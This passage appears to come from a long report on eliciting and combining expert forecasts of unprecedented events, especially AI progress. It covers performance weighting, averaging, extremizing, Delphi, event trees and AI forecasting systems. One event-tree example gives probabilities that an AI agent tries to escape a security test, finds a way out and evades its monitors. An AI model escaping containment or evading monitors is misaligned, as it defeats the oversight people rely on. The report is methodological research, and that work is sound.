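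Caution also becomes harder to defend as data accumulate. After ten months, the two rates lead to levels that differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is hard to detect with a single noisy measurement. After 20 months, the factor is 6.5. Staying near a seven-month doubling time was reasonable in the spring of 2025 but much less so in April 2026, when METR had re-estimated the trend using more models.

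A list of forecasts that were too low isn't enough to separate bias from caution. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test compares how far a forecast moved with the error that remained. The size of a revision shouldn't predict that error if forecasters use new information well. For example, if a panel raises its forecasts by 10 points on average and the outcomes are typically another 10 points higher, the panel is moving only half as far as it should. If the outcomes are typically below the revised forecasts, it is moving too far.

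An experiment could isolate anchoring more directly by showing half of a panel last year's benchmark score first and the other half the latest score first, then giving everyone the full history. Any difference that remained would come from the starting number, because both halves would have the same information. It would also help if forecasters recorded the probability that a faster rate will last and what they expect to see in six months if it does. LEAP's repeated questions could supply data for Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, but the forecasts would have to cover several speed-ups, including some that fade.

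## Whether a good track record identifies the right forecasters

An official who had known in 2025 which forecasters of time horizons to believe would not have needed to settle the argument about trends. The obvious way to choose forecasters is by their past accuracy. The Classical Model does this with seed questions, and superforecasters are identified the same way. This works only if the new question requires the same skill as the old ones.

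### Testing the weights on held-out questions

The ideal test of performance weights would compare them with equal weights on the target questions, but analysts seldom learn the answers to those. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore divided each study's seed questions into two parts. They calculated the weights from one part and scored the pooled forecasts on the other. In their main comparison, they used 80% of the questions to set the weights. A study with ten seed questions allows 45 such splits, and they averaged the results over all of them.

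The comparison covered 33 studies conducted between 2006 and early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. The combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weights. When the same questions both set the weights and tested them, the ratio was 3.36, so much of the apparent advantage came from fitting the weights to known answers. Results also varied between studies, from a ratio of 0.44 in the worst to about 7.5 in the best.

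The gain came from narrower intervals. On the held-out questions, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but only three-quarters of the calibration score. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights did better overall in 42 of them, although their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so the loss is small, and doubling the information score roughly halves the length of a 90% interval. This trade-off is good for familiar questions but may be bad for an event with no precedent in the record, because a shorter interval is more likely to miss it.

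Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights on held-out questions. He removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the work to 40. Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail to test the forecast on it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%.

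The reply is convincing about the size of the advantage on seed questions, but it doesn't address the more basic objection that a target question about an unprecedented event is not exchangeable with the seed questions. The held-out questions are close to exchangeable with the questions that set the weights, because both come from an arbitrary split of the same list. The same analyst wrote them all, usually about the same subject, and may have dropped any that looked odd, as the analysts on La Réunion did.

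Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due only to luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary if nobody had lasting skill. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues concede, however, that the results might not extend to the target questions if the differences arise from something particular to the seed questions.

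Even when some experts are better forecasters than others, a short list of questions may not identify them. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions (questions with known answers, used to score the experts), Cooke and colleagues calculated how much weight each expert would get from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

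Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities. They also describe a panel that had to forecast the effects of a parasite in an oyster species where it was new. No data existed on that pair, so the analysts asked the panel about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. These questions were sensible, but they tested what the experts knew about each organism separately, while the target question was about the two together.

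### Whether skill carries over to other subjects and longer periods

Political forecasts offer a rare chance to check long-range predictions against outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

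Tetlock and colleagues' reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. These are the five with the highest:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | no |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | no |

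Given one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that did not, the specialists would have assigned the first a higher probability of doing so about 97% of the time, and the generalists 89%. The specialists were almost as accurate at 25 years as at five. When forecasting borders, both groups' accuracy fell much faster as the time horizon grew.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them, but borders change for too many different reasons to be checked this way. The explanation is plausible, but Treisman proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on two subjects. Few forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons (four of 13 in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997), and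 only three countries acquired them. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have vanished quickly.

Tetlock and colleagues selected subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years, to make the task hard but possible. Their results show that a forecast can stay accurate for 25 years if the process is slow and regular, but they don't show that anyone can forecast a first occurrence.

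In the XPT, superforecasters' skill at short-range political and economic questions did not carry over to AI, where the subject experts did better. Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI beforehand should now favour the experts' probabilities by a factor of about 65 if the four AI outcomes were independent, but by only 3.7 if a single fact decided them all. Either way, anyone choosing forecasters for AI benchmarks should look at the forecasters' record on AI rather than their overall score. Using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' would still have removed only part of the error.

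Reputation is an even weaker guide than a record in another subject. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity to rate how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions in their field. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them, even at workshops where most participants had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. The ratings had little to do with accuracy. For the final answers, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across six workshops, where a negative number means higher-status people were more accurate.

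None of these correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had at most 25 people, too few to detect a weak correlation. Five of the six were negative, and they average about −0.2, so status may account for about 5% of the differences in accuracy, much less than the participants expected. The average of a group's answers after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded member's own answers, or more accurate.

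### When the important questions change

Some people do have a good record on AI itself. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that they earned it when the main uncertainty was technical, and that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide what happens. ("Alpha" is investors' word for an edge over the market.) The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and later work as agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it overestimated the surge in AI propaganda and wrongly predicted that the internet would divide into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI companies by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

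Nardo's examples come from one forecaster and that forecaster's later team, and a different set of examples might give a different result. AI Digest's survey for 2025 supports the argument with a larger group, since the same 421 people forecast benchmark results well and public concern about AI badly. Treisman's explanation also fits, because benchmark progress has followed fairly steady trends, whereas a government's reaction to an AI accident depends on who is in office, what else is in the news and how the accident happened.

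Nardo also observes that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 scenario, although a whole team worked on it and it looked less far ahead. This is weaker evidence that forecasting has become harder, because the 2021 scenario described a single future while *AI 2027* gave wide ranges of dates. Forecasters should widen their ranges as they learn how uncertain they are.

It is reasonable to leave political questions, such as an election or a vote on a bill, to superforecasters and technical questions to people with a record on AI. This division is less helpful for a question that involves both, such as how voters will respond if AI eliminates many jobs within a year. Nobody has a record on that combination, although superforecasters have experience with voters and AI specialists have experience with the technology.

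### How much averaging can remove

If no record identifies the right person, an analyst can consult many people and average them. How well this works depends on how far their errors have a common cause. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of V, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. The variance of the average's error is

V × (r + (1 − r)/n)

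If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 99% compared with a single forecast. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the variance by only about 40%, and the typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by just 22%. With the same correlation, five forecasters reduce the variance by 32% and 12 reduce it by 37%. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, where the gains from enlarging a panel diminish beyond about five to 12 people.

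An unprecedented event probably raises r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, because forecasters have all learned from the same record, which leaves out the relevant possibility. A larger panel then makes the average forecast more stable but not much more accurate, and people can easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

One forecaster with different sources of error can reduce a panel's error more than many similar ones. Suppose the panel of 100 with r = 0.6 gains a member who is as accurate as the others but whose errors are independent of theirs. If the analyst gives that person the best weight, about 38%, the variance falls from 0.604V to 0.377V. That is a 38% reduction, close to the 40% gained by adding the other 99 panelists to the first. Performance weights would not identify such a person, because they depend on individual accuracy and not on how the errors are related.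 Searching for people who disagree with the panel would not be enough either, since many dissenters are just less accurate.

The reliability of a combined forecast also depends on how an analyst averages the experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's but overlaps neither. Averaging the two probability distributions, as the Classical Model does, keeps both possibilities. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, forecasts made by averaging endpoints were so overconfident that a standard test would reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

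### Pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 100%

Averaging can also make a group too cautious. If each member has seen different evidence against an event, the group as a whole has more reason to doubt it than any one member does. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. A pooled forecast of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, squaring gives 1 to 81, and the new probability is

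1 / (1 + 81) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. The scores show what the analyst risks:

| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | −2.30 | −4.41 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Extremizing a forecast means moving it further from 50%. For example, squaring the odds of a 10% forecast lowers it to about 1.2%. Under the logarithmic score, this change worsens the score by 2.10 if the event happens and improves it by only 0.09 if it does not, so it helps on average only if the true chance is below about 4.2%, or one in 24. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 5.6%. The same operation would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI's gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad to about 0.06%, or one in 1,800.

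Squaring the odds is exactly right for two forecasters who both started at 50%, saw independent evidence and ended at 10%. If they saw the same evidence, the right answer is still 10%. Different starting points change the answer too, because the analyst has to count the evidence that moved each forecaster and not the forecast itself. With independent evidence and a shared base rate,

combined odds = base-rate odds × (first forecast's odds / base-rate odds) × (second forecast's odds / base-rate odds)

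Two forecasts of 10% then lead to very different conclusions:

| Base rate from which both started | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 71% |

If an event seemed very unlikely at first and two people independently raised their estimates to 10%, both have found reasons to think it more likely. Together those reasons are strong, so the combined forecast should be above 10%. Extremizing away from 50% would push it below 10%. The correct direction depends on the base rate, and an unprecedented event has no base rate that everyone accepts.

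According to Tetlock and colleagues, simple averaging is enough when forecasters have roughly the same information and disagree because of random mistakes. More complex methods do better when forecasters have different information, but the analyst needs to know what the forecasters believed at the start. Neither approach corrects an error that everyone shares, and if everyone is too doubtful, extremizing makes the error larger. Forecasters predicting a first occurrence in AI mostly read the same papers and benchmark results, so leaving the pooled forecast alone is safer than squaring its odds.

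### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are the newest candidates for a forecasting panel, and their record on ordinary questions improved quickly in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In February, superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel gave a median date of 2028 for AI to beat the superforecasters' score, and experts gave 2030. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that the difference from skilled human forecasters was no longer statistically detectable.

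Tournaments gave similar results. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't regard them as proof that AI systems equal human forecasters. BenWilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), published on Metaculus in September, reports that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead on a different set of questions. Most of the AI systems are specialised, and Alexander wrote in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

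Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raises several objections to the benchmark. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems now answer, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where fast access to data helps most. Developers also enter many systems every two weeks, and one of them may eventually beat the mark by luck. If a system had a 5% chance of doing so in each round, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be

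1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74

or 74%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are sound. They apply with less force to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines answer the same questions at the same time.

None of these results covers events without precedent. AI systems and leading human forecasters both gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and both made the same error. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". People have the same limitation because they also learn from what has already happened.

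AI forecasting systems and people probably share a blind spot. The systems are trained on people's writing, and developers can improve them only on questions that have resolved. Most of those questions are short-range, so the systems may learn to expect slow change, as people do. De Neufville considers AI's greatest advantage to be its ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. This thoroughness is valuable for forecasting an election, but more research into an old base rate doesn't reveal that the rate has stopped applying.

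One miss shared by people and AI systems is too little evidence of how closely their errors correlate in general. That correlation matters more than which of them is slightly more accurate. If a human panel and an AI system have equal error variances and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts removes only 5% of the variance, compared with 40% if the correlation is 0.2. Consulting ten AI systems may add little to consulting one if they run on the same few underlying models.

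Researchers can run experiments on forecasting systems that they cannot run on people. They could train a system only on text from before the XPT and ask it the four AI questions, much as others withheld strong cyclones from a weather model. A low forecast would suggest that the written record was misleading, while a high one would suggest that the record contained evidence for a higher forecast and that people had given it too little weight. The researchers would have to exclude later knowledge, including any that had influenced the system's design.

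According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than at ordinary ones. People at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions in November 2026. The institute is now running tests with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which they cannot do with real history. They can then compare a forecast of 5% with how often the event happens. But the rules of the game stay the same in every replay, so a system that learns to forecast it well has not shown that it can recognise when the rules have changed.

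## Which elicitation procedures still help

Analysts who can't tell in advance which forecasters to trust can still control how they ask the questions. Psychologists and risk analysts have developed procedures for asking them, each meant to correct a particular error, and have tested most of these on questions whose answers soon became known. Some procedures help experts make better use of their experience, so they are of little use for events outside it. Others catch misread questions and contradictory answers, which can occur on any subject.

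### Bounds before a best guess

The ranges people give are usually too narrow. Haran, in a dissertation on this kind of overconfidence, notes that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. One remedy is the four-step question, in which the analyst asks an expert for the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and then how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two bounds. Asking for the bounds first is meant to make experts think about extreme cases before they have a number to anchor on.

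Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, ran three studies, each with 21 to 34 specialists who predicted disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question seemed to work better than asking for an 80% interval directly, though the advantage could have been anywhere from negligible to large.

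Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that an analyst can't compare directly, so the analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common level:

new bound = best guess + (old bound − best guess) × (common level / expert's level)

Suppose an expert expects a benchmark score of 40%, gives a range of 30% to 60%, and is 60% confident in that range. The formula multiplies the distance from 40% to each end of the range by 80/60, or about 1.33, which gives an 80% interval of about 27% to 67%. The formula is simple, but if errors follow a bell curve, it makes the interval too narrow, because the 80% interval should be about 1.5 times as wide as the original range.

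Whether people give their best guess first or last matters less than the theory suggests. In three online experiments, adults answered general-knowledge questions and estimated how other people had behaved. Their intervals, rescaled to 80% confidence, contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time, with no significant difference between the two orders. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last.

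Haran's own method divides the whole range of possible values into bins, and experts give a probability for each. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it. It could help with unprecedented events, because experts have to consider values they would otherwise ignore. But someone has to choose the bins, and an analyst choosing them for temperatures in the Pacific Northwest in 2020 might have stopped at 36°C. The region reached 39.7°C a year later. An open-ended top bin would have included that temperature, although experts might still have given it almost no probability.

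### Discussion between two rounds of answers

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, see the other experts' anonymous answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. The method is meant to spread information and to stop senior or confident people from dominating. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average, which makes the second aim sensible.

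The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi. Experts first study the question and give private answers, usually in the four-step format. A facilitator shows them how the group's answers differ and leads a discussion of evidence and wording. The experts then give second private answers, which don't have to agree, and the analyst averages them.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish and the number of days with warm water. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave first answers, and 58 stayed for the second round. The typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth for 9 of the 13 scorable questions (69%) before the discussion and 10 (77%) after it. Individuals who changed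 their best guesses typically improved two-thirds of the ones they changed, but most people changed only about three.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come simply from asking people to think again. Hemming and colleagues also suspect participants stayed close to the past data they were given, and some extended the data in a straight line. This worked acceptably well on the reef, but they question how well it would work if conditions differed substantially from the earlier data. They recommend withholding background data until after the first round, so that experts start from their own judgement.

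Discussion can also make a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose five experts give an event chances of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. After seeing these answers, each moves halfway to the median, giving 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 35%. The range is half as wide, but the median is still 10% and the experts have learned only what the others think. If the expert who said 60% had noticed a new danger, the lower second answer obscures part of that warning. An analyst should therefore keep and publish the first answers.

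In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried the protocol on a danger with little precedent. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, and asked how much a language model would raise it. The experts gave an estimate for each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the 25% starting figure may have anchored their estimates.

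Conversations after the workshop confirmed that two experts had misread the question, and Murray and colleagues excluded their answers. Experts can misread a question about an unprecedented event as easily as any other, and an analyst can discover this by talking to them, without any record of past events. Discussion also helps when one expert knows something relevant that the others don't, but it can't supply a possibility that nobody in the group has thought of.

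It also requires experts, and participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that enough people understood both AI development and the fields it might endanger. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the whole panel, including the facilitator, with language models. Human experts would remember their earlier answers, but the models can be run again without a record of theirs, so an analyst can repeat an elicitation with one change, such as a different piece of evidence, and see how much the answers shift.

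In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to nine human experts and a panel of simulated ones. The humans disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI, and predicted a smaller increase in total risk. Nobody knows which panel was more accurate, but the simulated experts' greater confidence about the least familiar cases is a reason to be cautious about relying on them.

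### Reasons against one's own forecast

A forecaster who has reached an answer tends to look for evidence that supports it. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to write down reasons for or against their answers to general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved only when people wrote reasons against their answers. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig later asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think about why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without these instructions.

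The questions had known answers, and participants often had relevant knowledge that they had failed to use. Forecasters in mid-2025 who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem could have written that a company might set thousands of agents to work on one, which was a reason to raise their forecast, or that AI might fail to produce new ideas, which was a reason to lower it. Listing reasons brings such possibilities to mind but doesn't show how much weight they deserve.

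Delphi is most useful when a forecast depends on an explicit argument, because critics can then look for ways the argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using Delphi to estimate the probability of each such failure. For example, an argument might depend on the claim that a developer will take a system offline within a day if it stops being safe. To judge this claim, experts have to forecast whether executives would accept the commercial cost. Knowledge of companies may be more useful for this than knowledge of AI.

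### Event trees and the paths they leave out

An event tree divides a forecast into steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. The method is meant for events too complicated to judge all at once, and it lets experts with different knowledge estimate different steps.

Suppose a panel wants the chance that an AI agent will get into outside computer systems during a security test this year. The panel gives a 30% chance that an agent will try to leave the test environment, a 20% chance that it will then find a way out, and a 50% chance that the monitors will fail to stop it. The answer is

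0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. But nobody on the panel has considered that an engineer might leave the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. If there is a 5% chance that an agent gets out this way, independently of the other path, the total is

1 − (0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Better estimates of the three listed steps would not have revealed the error. Only a different list would have.

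Trees can also produce estimates that are too low when the panel forgets that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. If his chance at each of the last five stages had been 90% once he had survived the one before, the overall estimate would have been 30%. When a candidate survives two stages that were expected to eliminate him, the forecaster has probably misjudged the race.

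Dividing an event into alternative ways it could happen raises the forecast, whereas dividing it into steps that must all happen lowers it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average, but when others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the total was 73%. An analyst can therefore move a forecast in either direction without any new evidence. An easy way to check for both effects is to ask the panel for a direct estimate as well and have them explain any large difference.

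The number of estimates soon becomes a burden. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* describes a pilot study at Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, that used a Bayesian network, a more flexible relative of the event tree, with 30 linked variables. If an eruption in such a network depends on three warning signs that are each present or absent, experts have to give its probability for all eight combinations, some of which may rarely occur. Each variable in the study had only two possible states, which kept the number of estimates down but made the 11 experts uneasy about where to draw the line between them.

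Murray and colleagues' nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. If AI raised each of these by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high, but the estimate would be 16 times too low if experts underestimated each quantity by a factor of two. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and value the models partly for showing where experts disagree. That benefit doesn't depend on the attacks resembling past ones.

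### Probability for outcomes not on the list

A panel can allow for paths it has missed by adding "something else" to the list, but people rarely give that option enough probability. In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw a diagram without several major causes, including ignition faults. Moving the probability of those causes to "all other problems" would have raised it to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they knew the missing causes well.

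The mechanics could have remembered those causes, but when an event is unprecedented, the missing outcome may be one that nobody has seen. An analyst can lengthen the list by asking many people for possibilities before they hear one another's. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* collected issues this way for a group to discuss. However long the list becomes, the analyst still has to decide how much probability to leave for outcomes that are not on it.

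A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough starting point. If a record contains cases of various kinds, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

If someone sorts 40 surprising AI developments by cause and eight of the causes appear only once, the Good-Turing rule gives a 20% chance (8/40) that the next surprise will have a new cause. The estimate depends on how finely the causes are divided, and the rule assumes that new causes will keep appearing much as before. Even so, it gives forecasters a number that others can check, instead of a guess.

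Forecasters lose little by leaving some probability for outcomes they haven't listed. A forecaster who sets aside 5% and spreads the other 95% over the listed outcomes in the same proportions as before loses only 0.05 on the logarithmic score if a listed outcome happens. If an unlisted one happens, the score is −3.0 instead of minus infinity. Officials can't make specific plans for an unlisted outcome, but the chance of one is a reason to keep money and staff in reserve.

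### Widening intervals by past misses

Analysts can also correct overconfidence after the experts have answered. If an expert's past 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time, the analyst can widen the next one. When errors follow a bell curve, the necessary factor is the width that would have given the stated percentage, divided by the width that gives the percentage the expert actually achieved:

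| Stated confidence | How often the intervals contained the truth | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.1% (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' specialists) | 1.3 |
| 80% | 57.7% (forecasts of AI companies' revenue in 2025) | 1.6 |
| 90% | about 50% (typical in research on overconfidence) | 2.4 |

The analyst should widen the interval on a logarithmic scale when the quantity grows by multiplication, as a time horizon does. A forecast of four hours with an 80% interval of two to eight hours allows for being off by a factor of two either way. Making the interval 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale raises that factor to 2^1.6, or about three, so the new interval runs from about 1.3 to 12 hours.

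Averaging several people's intervals has a similar effect, and Park and Budescu found that several simple ways of combining intervals reduced overconfidence. One method, called enveloping, uses the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. This can produce a very wide range, but it keeps the views of the one or two people who expect something extreme.

The correction assumes that future errors will be about as large as past ones. The revenue figure in the table is weak evidence of that because it rests on a single outcome. Widening also doesn't move the centre of the forecast, so if experts consistently expect too little progress, half of the extra width goes to low values that were never likely. And a widening factor learned from ordinary benchmark results would be too small after a change in how developers build AI. Wider intervals are still better than ones known to be too narrow,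 but they can't be trusted to contain the true value as often as stated.

### Forecasts that expire

A forecast can become outdated long before its target date. The usual remedy is to ask the panel again at regular intervals. When a quantity grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in six months, so even a six-month-old forecast started from an outdated level.

Panels forecasting AI could also adopt the Montserrat panel's rule that an assessment expires at the next significant event, and name in advance the events that would cancel their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would require planners to revise assumptions behind long timelines: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first, but without companies' internal data they could only infer the second from indirect signs.

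A list of named events will omit those nobody expected, so it also needs a general rule, such as cancelling a forecast whenever a related measurement falls outside the panel's interval. The intervals must be wide enough to avoid frequent false alarms. If a panel follows ten independent measurements and uses well-calibrated 90% intervals, at least one measurement will fall outside its interval about 65% of the time. With 99% intervals, the figure is about 10%.

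No trial has compared panels that use cancelling events with panels that don't. Cancelling events could still help when a new event doesn't resemble old ones, because the panel only has to notice that its assumptions have failed, as the staff at Kīlauea did in 2018. The second forecast may be no better than the first, but officials at least stop relying on a number the panel no longer believes.

### Asking the same thing in different words

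When experts have no firm estimate in mind, the wording of a question can strongly affect their answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tested this in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

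Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

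The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half of the researchers named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any statistical processing:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
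|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name the year when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task put it 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 40 years away. An official who saw only one of these answers could not tell that the wording of the question had changed the forecast by a factor of two.

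Asking a question in both forms shows how much a forecast depends on the wording. This works even for an event that has never happened, because it only requires comparing the answers with each other. The comparison doesn't show which answer is right, so Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight. Adamczewski also combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident in the case for merging them, but he also found that people had reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result, so most readers had seen only the earlier of the two dates.

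Repeating a question in the same words gives better evidence of whether experts have changed their minds than of when a development will happen. The forecast for tasks moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier by 2023. The wording can't account for this shift, because even the researchers who were asked for probabilities in 2023, which produces later dates, expected a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022.

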